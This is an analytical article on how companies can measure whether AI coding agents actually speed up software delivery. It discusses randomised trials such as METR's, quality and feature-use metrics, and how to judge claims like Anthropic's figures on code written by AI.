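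The gap between felt and measured speed is a more lasting problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the difference comes from people using AI for extra tasks that are quick but not worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. A company can ask its developers how much faster they feel, but it shouldn't use their answers in place of a measurement.

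### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more varied projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results in February 2026 along with an explanation of why they don't trust them. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones had worked on more than 800 tasks:

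| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new estimates point to faster work, but their intervals include the possibility of no effect. The intervals are also wide given the large number of tasks, so the sample sizes above are probably minimums.

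METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured, because the trial missed the people and the work that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they hadn't submitted some of their tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This had already begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended work that was hard to describe neatly.

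A trial's result can be badly biased if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 80% on the other half. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will find a saving of about 10%, however many tasks it includes.

Developers also left more tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the tasks they finished without AI would be quicker on average, making AI look less useful than it was.

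It is less certain that a trial without AI enthusiasts misses large gains, because the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about how much AI helps them. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced the time spent by about 6% across all tasks. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations therefore seem to partly predict how much time AI saves, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

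TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. The calculation is rough and its assumptions are deliberately generous, and it can't account for tasks like the one that takes 20 hours by hand, because developers kept those out of the data. METR is probably right that its figures are too low, but this trial can't show by how much.

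#### Several agents at once

Some developers in the second trial found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer starts three agents on three tasks at nine o'clock and finishes all three at noon, each task has taken three hours by the clock. If each would also have taken three hours by hand, the trial will show no gain, although the developer has done nine hours' work in three.

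Counting only the time the developer spent on each task would fix this in principle, but few people can say afterwards how they divided a morning between three agents, and the time lost switching between tasks doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

A company whose developers work like this could randomise by week instead of by task. Each developer would use agents in some weeks and not in others, and the company would add up the estimated hours of the tasks they completed each week. If a developer completes tasks estimated at 60 hours in a typical week with agents and 30 in a week without, output has doubled, no matter how many agents ran at once. Developers would have to take tasks in a set order, or they would save the tedious ones for a week with agents. The company would also need a rule for tasks that are half finished on Friday.

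### Trials of 2026 agents

There is still little randomised evidence on current agents, and neither of the two most relevant trials followed developers through their normal work at a company.

METR's newest trial avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

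Nobody in METR's trial had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part. METR can also track the script's running time as a score throughout the eight hours, and comparing how long people take to reach the same score avoids arguments about when a task is finished. But the trial covers only one task, which suits this kind of scoring. It can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and because each person can do the task only once, it can't compare the same person's work with each model.

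In the other trial, people used an agent for their own work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company randomly gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code in a trial launched in March 2026. None of them had used coding agents before. Over the next six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they didn't submit or post more papers.

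Six months is short for academic research, so more papers may follow. The control group was free to use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those offered Claude Code. The trial therefore measures the effect of two free months of Claude Code on people who could already get AI elsewhere, which is probably much smaller than the effect of moving from no AI to daily use of an agent.

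Anthropic also surveyed researchers and found that those who had chosen to adopt agents produced more research than those who hadn't. Without the randomised trial, readers could easily have credited the agents with all of that difference. The trial's finding of no extra papers is somewhat more credible because Anthropic sells Claude Code and had no commercial reason to prefer that result.

### Workable substitutes

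A company has some advantages over METR, whose participants were volunteers choosing their own tasks. It can have a product manager take tasks from the top of the backlog, so that developers can't hold any back. It can also keep every assigned task in the analysis and treat abandoned ones as unfinished, as it would when timing features. Developers may still resent working without AI, and some will quietly use it anyway, but they will probably accept a two-week trial more readily than a six-month one. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials for the same reason.

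METR expects trials to become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI keeps growing. But a trial needs fewer tasks to detect a larger effect. If AI turns 20-hour jobs into 2-hour jobs, a dozen tasks would be enough to show it, and a company could afford that many.

#### Comparing two levels of AI

If working without AI is not an option, Shore suggests comparing heavy use of expensive AI with light use of cheap AI. The accounting company could let developers use the best available agent on half of their tasks, and only autocomplete and a cheap chatbot on the rest. It would estimate, assign and time the tasks as before.

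Comparing two levels of AI access is often closer to the decision a company faces, since few are considering giving up AI altogether but many want to know whether the expensive subscription is worth it. The result can't show how much faster the company is than before it had any AI. The difference between two levels will also often be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, and the company would need about 1,100 tasks to detect a 10% saving.

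#### Assigning whole teams

A company can also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then have no reason to hold back particular tasks. METR notes that this makes refusal a bigger problem, because half the developers would have no AI at all, and that detecting an effect takes more data.

Assigning whole teams also means that colleagues who review each other's code all work in the same way. Introducing the tools team by team in random order makes refusal less of a problem, because everyone gets them eventually. But a small company has few teams to assign. With four teams, there are only six ways to choose the two that get AI. Even if both of those teams improve more than both of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. With eight teams, there are 70 ways to choose four, as in the example with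 eight tasks.

#### Without random assignment

Companies that can't assign anything at random will get much rougher estimates. METR's analysis of agent transcripts gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its own staff on tasks where they used Claude Code. Its author considers these figures a soft upper limit and believes the true gains were substantially lower.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Few companies will get an outside review this thorough, and METR still couldn't tell whether the pace had risen slightly or nearly tripled.

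### Why faster tasks need not mean faster releases

A company's developers can finish tasks sooner without customers getting anything sooner, just as the social scientists started more projects without submitting more papers. Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, and Chen and Stratton found inside firms, that much of the gain can disappear between writing code and releasing it.

A trial that assigns individual tasks is poorly suited to detecting a bottleneck that AI causes. Suppose AI lets developers open more pull requests, and the wait for review grows from three days to six. Tasks done with and without AI join the same queue, so both wait six days, and comparing them doesn't reveal the added delay. The trial can show a 31% time saving in a quarter when every feature reached customers later than before.

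A company can find such a delay only by comparing groups that don't share reviewers, which usually means whole teams. A sensible plan is to randomise which tasks use the AI tools to find out whether they save developers time, then introduce the tools team by team and record each feature's release date. If tasks take 30% less time but features arrive no sooner, the company should next check how long finished code waits for review, testing and a decision to release.

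## Checking whether faster releases hold up and get used

A company can release more features sooner and still leave its customers worse off if the features break or nobody wants them. Neither problem lowers the number of features released, so a team under pressure can raise its speed by testing less. A company that measures speed therefore also needs metrics that get worse when teams test less. Harvey advises teams to pick metrics with "a healthy amount of tension between them".

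### Four companion measures

Change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. To calculate it, someone has to link each incident to the deployment that caused it. A team with feature flags can switch a faulty feature off without rolling anything back, so those switch-offs should count as failures too.

The deployment failure rate depends heavily on how much goes into each deployment. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, reports in *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* that on a typical workday it makes 12 to 14 deployments, containing about 70 pull requests in total, and has one to three reverts. If each revert belongs to a different deployment, between 7% and 25% of deployments fail, but only 1% to 4% of pull requests do. A company that makes smaller deployments can lower its failure rate without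 having fewer faults, so it should also report the number of failures.

Recovery time runs from the moment a failure first affects customers until the service works again. If it started at the first alert, a team that missed a failure for six days and then fixed it in 20 minutes would record a recovery time of only 20 minutes.

Repair share is the proportion of engineering time spent fixing anything released in the previous 90 days. The nearest standard measure is deployment rework rate, which DORA added in 2024. It is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made because of an incident on the live system. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* treats a rise in rework as an early warning about unchecked AI-assisted development. Time is a better unit than deployments here, because agents can make small repairs so quick that their number rises while the total time spent on them hardly changes.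 Honeycomb worries that such quick repairs tempt teams to treat symptoms and leave the cause alone. Few developers log their hours, but most can note at the end of a week how many half-days they spent on repairs.

Feature use is the share of intended users who still use a feature a set time after release, for example in the third month. Use in the first month is a poor guide to lasting use because some people try a new feature once and never again.

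| Measure | Where the data come from | When to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | Deployment log, flag history, incident tracker | A month after the deployments |
| Recovery time | Incident tracker | Every six months, since failures are few |
| Repair share | Repair tickets and developers' weekly notes | Every quarter, but not only the first one after adoption |
| Feature use | The program's usage log | In the third month after release |

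The wait should cover at least one full cycle of the customers' work. A fault in the accounting company's month-end report can't show up until the month ends, and a feature for annual accounts may take a year to check.

### When repairs absorb the gain

Here are invented figures for the accounting company's 24 engineers, before and after they get agents:

| | Quarter before | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|
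| Releases | 40 | 50 |
| Releases that only repair a recent one | 4 | 14 |
| Features delivered | 36 | 36 |
| Engineer-days available | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Engineer-days spent repairing recent releases | 144 (10%) | 360 (25%) |
| Engineer-days spent on features | 1,296 | 1,080 |
| Engineer-days per feature, without repairs | 36 | 30 |

The manager can report 25% more releases, but all ten additional releases are repairs. The tools cut the work per feature from 36 engineer-days to 30, which saves 216 engineer-days a quarter, but the additional repairs also take 216 engineer-days.

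If the company looked only at its feature list, it would see no gain and might cancel the tools. If it also looked at the share of engineers' time spent on repairs, it would see that it could try to reduce repairs instead. Getting that share back down to 10% would let it deliver about 43 features a quarter.

Repairs also lag behind releases. In the first quarter with agents, most of the code that needs repair was written before the company adopted them, so the company might really deliver those 43 features, announce a 20% gain, and fall back to 36 three months later, when the newer code needs repair too.

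### Whether early gains lasted in open-source projects

Two studies followed projects long enough to look for this pattern. Both use difference-in-differences and run SonarQube on each project every month. SonarQube scans code without executing it, lists warnings about possible faults, and scores "cognitive complexity", or how hard the code is to follow.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that never did. It dates adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* applies the same method to projects with at least ten pull requests by agents, most of which started in the spring and summer of 2025. It separates projects that showed signs of an AI code editor before their first agent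 from projects that never did.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters and comparison projects | 806 and 1,380 | 401 and 606 | 117 and 73 |
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

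Cursor's effect on speed was brief. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and after that neither commits nor lines added were significantly higher than expected. Agents had a lasting effect only in projects without an AI editor, where commits more than doubled in the first month and activity stayed above normal for the six months of follow-up. In projects with an AI editor, commits were 16 to 28% higher for about three months, but by the sixth month they were an estimated 35% below normal. That last estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 73 comparison projects.

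Messier code does not seem to be enough to explain why the gains faded. He and colleagues find that projects add fewer lines after their warnings and complexity rise, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's effect, and it rose by 42%. They think many developers probably tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Output did stay higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor configuration, although people may edit it more in busy months.

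The increase in warnings is also less alarming than it looks, because much of it came from projects having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for that, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still 9% higher. In the agent study, complexity in the projects with AI editors was already significantly higher two months before they first used an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

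Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that the AI tools of 2024 and 2025 made projects' code more complicated. They are much weaker evidence about speed, because they measure it by counting commits and lines of code. Neither measured whether the software failed more often.

### Reverts and incidents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closer to measuring failure. The study followed about 26,000 pull requests from popular public projects, up to July 2025, for 90 days after developers merged them. Reverts followed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

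This is evidence against a general loss of quality, but I wouldn't use it to choose an agent. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and searched its commit messages for reverts. This method misses rewrites that weren't labeled as reverts and could count the reversal of someone else's change. Fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from projects that also supplied human pull requests. People may also give Codex easier work than Devin.

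Figures from companies differ much more. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), the full report behind the comparison of low-use and high-use quarters, has the worst results. With high AI use, monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, bugs per pull request by 28.7%, and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Faros interprets the last figure to mean that a merged change is three times as likely to cause an incident.

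The incident figures don't fit together. If incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that developers merged 16% more of them. Presumably the averages come from different sets of teams, or a few extreme teams skew one of the averages. Faros also had no comparison group and reported only statistically significant results, so readers can't see which measures stayed flat. Chen and Stratton, who had a comparison group, found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

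Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* gives a more believable account of one company. Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, and by early 2026 its engineers were merging about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before:

| | 2024 average | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 18.5 | 32 | 53 |
| Compared with 2024 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Incidents per pull request, compared with 2024 | 1 | about 0.7 | about 1.15 |

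Data through March suggested that changes had become about a third safer, but by June they looked slightly riskier than in 2024. Honeycomb thinks incidents grow roughly in line with the number of changes, which seems right given how much quarterly counts vary by chance. None of the incidents was spectacular, which Honeycomb credits to precautions such as feature flags and limited access rights. Even if the risk per pull request stayed about the same, customers experienced nearly three times as many incidents per month.

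Intercom, which sells customer-service software, reports the opposite. In *2×*, Curran writes that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over 11 months while deployments doubled. The backlog of known defects shrank by 54% in the first months of 2026. Intercom's automated score for code quality declined as agents wrote more of the code, then recovered, improving for five weeks in a row.

Intercom's figures show that a company can speed up without more downtime, but they don't show how the failure rate changed. Downtime depends on both the number of failures and how long each one lasts, so it can fall when engineers recover faster, even if there are just as many failures. Intercom also reports that it reverts 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. Honeycomb points out that this comparison favours AI if people are left with the harder changes.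 It is more reliable to compare a company's total failures before and after it adopts AI, regardless of who wrote the code.

### Whether anyone uses the features

None of these measures would detect a feature that works perfectly but that nobody wanted. Nielsen (2026) makes this objection to Faros' throughput gains in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, arguing that they aren't meaningfully tied to customers' success. The objection also applies to the feature list.

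The simplest test is whether the people the feature was built for use it. Suppose 800 of the accounting company's customers read the monthly report. In the first month, 240 of them (30%) export it as a spreadsheet, and in the third month 96 (12%) do. Whether 12% is good depends on what the company expected, so the product manager should write down a target before release. A low target makes sense for some features, such as one that three large customers need in order to meet a legal requirement.

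The company can then compare features released before and after it adopted AI, at the same age. If it goes from releasing 36 features a quarter to 45, but average use falls from 30% of intended users to 20%, total use falls by about 17%, assuming the features have audiences of similar size. Something similar may have happened in the app stores, where Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps but no increase in total use. When building a feature takes little effort, a company may build ideas it used to reject for good reason.

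Retention, the share of customers who stay, is closer to what the company cares about. But customers who use the export will probably stay longer than those who don't, even if the export is worthless to them, because keen customers tend to stay longer and use more features.

A controlled launch avoids this problem. The company uses a feature flag to give the export to a random half of its customers and compares the two halves. It should randomise by customer rather than by individual user, because colleagues in one accounting department would notice the difference and share files.

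Detecting a change in cancellations takes a lot of customers. Suppose 2,000 customers get the export and 2,000 don't, and 80 of the first group and 100 of the second cancel over the next few months. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. To have a good chance of detecting a true fall in cancellations from 5% to 4%, the company would need about 6,700 customers in each group, and few single features will have an effect that big. Smaller companies can measure something the feature affects more directly, such as how many customers still contact support to ask for their data.

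Companies can also test many features at once by giving a random tenth of customers every new feature six months late. The gap between them and other customers measures what half a year of releases was worth. This is probably the most direct test of whether faster delivery matters. The customers who have to wait may complain, though, and fixes and security updates must still reach everyone.

### Why revenue and profit respond slowly

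Revenue is a poor early test of faster delivery. If the accounting company's customers pay by the year, a feature released in early March can't affect a cancellation until the customer's contract comes up for renewal. Only about a third of the contracts will come up for renewal by the end of June. Prices, competitors, the sales team and the economy also affect revenue, usually more than a few extra features do. Profit is an even worse early test, because the company pays for AI tools immediately and any gain comes later.

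The best-known figure on profit comes from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries conducted in May and June 2026. 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Around 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant.

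The survey can't show that AI coding tools fail to pay for themselves, though people often cite it as evidence of this. It covers every use of AI, from marketing to manufacturing, and only about a fifth of respondents said their organisations were using coding agents at scale. Each answer is one person's impression, and many employees have no way of knowing how AI affected profit. The share of companies reporting any effect could also have stayed flat while the effects at those companies grew. Some gains are also unrelated to release speed. For example, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

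### A one-page scorecard

Six measures fit on a page, and together they make it hard to look faster by neglecting something else. Here they are for the accounting company, continuing the example in which repairs absorbed the gain:

| | Measure | Before | After | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Features delivered in the quarter | 36 | 36 | At the end of the quarter |
| Time | Median days from issue to release, counting unfinished features | 50 | 44 | Two months later |
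| Quality | Deployments that failed | 3 of 40 | 6 of 50 | One month later |
| Quality | Engineering time spent repairing recent releases | 10% | 25% | At the end of the quarter |
| Use | Features that met their target for use in the third month | 22 of 36 | 21 of 36 | Three months later |
| Cost | AI tools, including tokens | $5,400 | $90,000 | At the end of the quarter |

Recovery time isn't on the page because most companies have too few failures in a quarter to measure it reliably. A company with long outages should report recovery time instead of the failure count.

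The cost row should be compared with the engineers' pay. At $45,000 per engineer, the company spends about $1.08 million a quarter on pay, so the additional $84,600 for tools raises its total cost by about 8%. Three more features a quarter would keep the cost per feature the same. Curran makes a similar argument about Intercom, where total cost per pull request halved while spending on AI rose steeply, but a company should use cost per feature instead. Tinkoff and colleagues found that one in five respondents' organisations were already limiting their use of AI because of cost.

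A company can fill in the delivery row on the last day of the quarter, but it has to wait another three months to fill in the use row. If it announces its results before then, it will sometimes have to retract them.

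## Judging what companies say about their own speed

Most people who hear that AI has made a company faster can't look at its release dates or incident records. All they have is a number from a press release, a prospectus or a consultant's report. Six questions are usually enough to tell how much it is worth:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What did the company count? | Lines, tasks, releases and features can move in different directions |
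| Per whom? | Totals grow with hiring, and figures per engineer grow with layoffs |
| Against which baseline? | Almost any quarter looks fast next to a bad one |
| Over what period? | One good month may not last |
| What else changed? | New staff, new products or better planning can also speed up delivery |
| Who gains from the number? | Companies tend to publish the figures that help them |

People who benefit from a number may be telling the truth, but they probably chose it from several. This applies equally to people who sell AI tools and people who sell fixes for AI tools that disappoint.

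### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public for the first time. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

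The second figure does well on some of the questions. It is per engineer, so hiring can't explain it. The baseline is a full year before interactive agents arrived, and the period measured is a whole quarter. But it is less clear what Anthropic counted. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, and doesn't give the share of generated code that goes live without human edits.

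Anthropic benefits from the number because it sells Claude and is now selling shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having each model help build the next. Investors will find that plan more credible if Claude already multiplies what engineers produce. But shareholders can sue over a false prospectus, so the figures are probably right for whatever Anthropic counted.

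Anthropic's figures show that its engineers produce far more code than in 2024 and that Claude writes nearly all of it. Verbose code probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Even if Claude used eight lines where a person would use one, the remaining increase would be more than fivefold. But neither figure measures how many features Anthropic released or when, so its customers could be getting new features ten times as fast as in 2024, or only slightly faster.

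The number has also changed meaning as it spread. The headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presents 45 times the code as 45 times the productivity. Anthropic had warned against this reading in June, when the figure was much smaller. *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

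#### From 8 times to 45 times in one quarter

If both multiples measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second quarter and the third. Better models may explain some of the rise, but the figures may also measure different things. The June figure counts code the typical engineer merged, while the October figure is an average of code "contributed", which might include code that nobody merged.

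A few people who run many agents at once can also raise an average. Suppose ten engineers wrote equal amounts in 2024. If nine now write 8 times as much and the tenth writes 378 times as much, their average output is 45 times what it was.

The two October figures can also be checked against each other. If code per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and Claude writes 90% of it, the other 10% is 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. People are unlikely to type several times more code by hand now that they have agents. Claude's share could be nearer 98%, the two figures could use different units, or the remainder could include files that no person wrote. Anthropic says that some of the lines it didn't attribute to Claude in its June figures came from such files.

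#### How much faster 45 times the code could make a team

Anthropic itself brings up Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only one part gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that sped up, and s is how many times as fast that part became. In the 2017 field study by Meyer, coding took about a quarter of a developer's day. If coding became 45 times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would be 1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.0056) = 1.32 times as fast. If coding had taken half the day, the whole job would be 1.96 times as fast.

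This isn't an estimate for Anthropic, because producing 45 times as much code doesn't mean coding 45 times as fast, and Claude also helps with other steps. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge, but the company still describes human review as a new bottleneck, as we would expect from the formula. In an outside review, METR estimated that models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. This also suggests a gain far below 45 times, although METR measured research progress, not features.

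Anthropic has published better evidence than line counts. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and self-estimates are a poor substitute for measurements. The company also reports that in April Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in its programming interface by a factor of a thousand. Fixes should be counted separately from features, but unlike a line count, these had a result that customers could notice.

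### "Share of code written by AI"

The share of code written by AI is the number of lines AI wrote divided by the total number of lines, so it has all the problems of a line count, though it looks more like a measure of how much work AI has taken over.

Suppose the accounting company delivers ten features, five written by agents and five by people. If each feature takes 1,000 lines, the AI share of the code is 50%. If the agents use 3,000 lines per feature instead, the share rises to 75% (15,000 of 20,000 lines), but customers still get ten features. The company can also raise the share without delivering more features by having agents write scripts that run once.

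The share depends heavily on which code counts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said that autumn that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes this. Redwood, an AI safety research group, drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees:

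| Period | AI share at Anthropic | What counts as code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | about 50% | Merged lines | Redwood's estimate |
| Autumn 2025 | closer to 90% than 50% | Anything useful, including scripts that ran once | Redwood's estimate |
| May 2026 | over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | over 90% | "Contributions" | Anthropic's filing |

Measured by merged lines, the share rose from about half to more than 80% by May, but the headline figure was "90%" in both 2025 and 2026. Someone who followed only the headlines might have concluded that nothing had changed. The choice of definition can therefore hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

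Even when it is well defined, the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster people work. If AI writes 90% of the code, people write a tenth of it, but they would be ten times as fast only if they spent no time requesting, checking or repairing AI's lines, would otherwise have written all of those lines themselves, and had no work besides writing code.

Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as fast if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader replied that a speedup of less than four times would be surprising, since developers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. Redwood's guess is no better supported than the reader's, because neither had a count of finished work. Redwood's argument that nobody knows how AI's share of code translates into speed is better supported.

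### What a company's release notes can show

Companies that announce a fast feature often give a single example. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reports that Anthropic used Claude Code to build Cowork, a feature that automates work with files, in about ten days. That is quick, but a company will usually pick its fastest project to talk about. A reader would also need to know whether the ten days began with the idea or the first commit, and how long similar features used to take.

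Dated release notes are better evidence of how often a company releases features than its claims about its speed, because they also list features the company doesn't promote. A reader can compare the release notes of an AI laboratory and an ordinary software company in an afternoon or two.

The product must predate interactive agents. For Anthropic, the Claude apps are therefore a better choice than Claude Code, which only appeared in February 2025. The first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026 are reasonable periods to compare, because they cover the same season and fall before and after these agents arrived. Archived copies of the older release notes are safer where they exist, because companies sometimes reorganise or shorten the notes later.

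Next, the reader copies every entry into a spreadsheet, hides the dates, and sorts the entries by the same rules a company would use for its own feature list. New models need their own category, since a better model can improve everything a customer does with the product but take up only one line in the notes. The reader then restores the dates and counts the features and the days with a release.

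Here are invented results for a fast-growing AI laboratory and the accounting company:

| | January to June 2024 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI laboratory** | | | |
| Entries in the notes | 60 | 240 | +300% |
| Features | 24 | 60 | +150% |
| Product engineers | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Features per engineer | 0.24 | 0.20 | −17% |
| **Accounting company** | | | |
| Entries in the notes | 90 | 150 | +67% |
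| Features | 72 | 84 | +17% |
| Product engineers | 24 | 24 | 0% |
| Features per engineer | 3.0 | 3.5 | +17% |

The laboratory has sped up, since its customers get two and a half times as many features as before. But it has three times as many engineers, and each delivers slightly less than before. The accounting company's gain is small enough to be chance. A "feature" in one company's notes may be ten times the size of one in the other's, so each company should be compared only with its own past.

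Engineering headcount is the hardest row for an outsider to fill in. Annual reports usually give only total staff, and the number of engineers can grow much faster or slower than that. Without the number of engineers, the comparison can still show whether customers get more features, but not whether AI is the reason.

Release notes give only the date each feature was released, so they can't show how long it took. For products with a public list of feature requests, the reader can match each feature to the date it was first requested. The calculation should also include requests that are still open.

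### Why AI laboratories may be unrepresentative

Engineers at an AI laboratory can use its strongest models before customers can. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview while it was still internal. They are also probably less likely to be limited by a token budget than developers at an ordinary firm, since Anthropic has roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing.

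Their code is also different. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has no twenty-year-old systems to work around. In a study of one company, He and colleagues found that most of the gain was in newer code. Labs also write a lot of code for experiments that customers never see, and the amount of that code can grow without affecting the product.

Staff have another reason to use the tools even when they save no time, because doing so tests the company's own product. Redwood Research notes that this can raise the share of code written by AI while adding little speed.

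But laboratories don't necessarily gain more than other companies. Research has to wait for training runs and experiments to finish, and faster coding doesn't shorten those. Anthropic expects that the pace of fully automated AI development would depend on the available computing power. An accounting company doesn't have this wait, so some of its features might reach customers sooner than a laboratory's would with the same tools.

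In a year or so, ordinary companies will probably write code much as AI laboratories do now, because they get similar models later. The laboratories are a much weaker guide to how soon a hospital supplier or a bank will release that code, since better models don't remove the need for outside approvals.

### What executives and developers report

Bain, a management consultancy, reports that 53% of companies see faster release cycles and shorter time to market, and 63% see higher output per engineer. The first figure is the share of companies that report a gain, not the size of the gain, so a company that releases two days sooner counts as much as one that releases twice as often. It also combines how often companies release with how long each feature takes.

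In the same brief, Bain writes that most companies still see only single-digit improvements in efficiency, while many executives expect gains of five to ten times over the next several years. The small gains are consistent with the 53%, because half of all companies can be slightly faster. Bain advises companies on reorganising this kind of work, so a gap between present results and expectations could help it win clients.

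#### One survey and its opposite headlines

Accounts of the same survey can differ widely, as coverage of Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience 2026* shows. *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes* (Harris, 2026) claims in its headline that developers are "shipping software at record pace", while *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (Schröder, 2026) leads with falling time savings.

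The survey covered more than 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders worldwide. According to Schröder, 87% of the practitioners agreed that AI tools help them write and ship code faster. Someone who writes code faster but ships it no sooner could reasonably agree. An opinion survey also can't show that the pace of releases is a record, which would require counting releases over several years.

The more pessimistic headline deserves as much caution. The share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at 26%. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but the two surveys asked different people. Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2026.

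Developers may also have changed their baseline. In 2025, many could remember working without AI, but a year later they may have been comparing new tools with last year's. A developer who finishes a task ten hours early and immediately starts another may not feel they saved any time, although the company gets more done. Earlier answers were just as unstable. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* puts the share who reported saving any time at 38% in 2024, and the 2025 survey put it at 99%. Delivery speed can't have changed nearly that much in a year.

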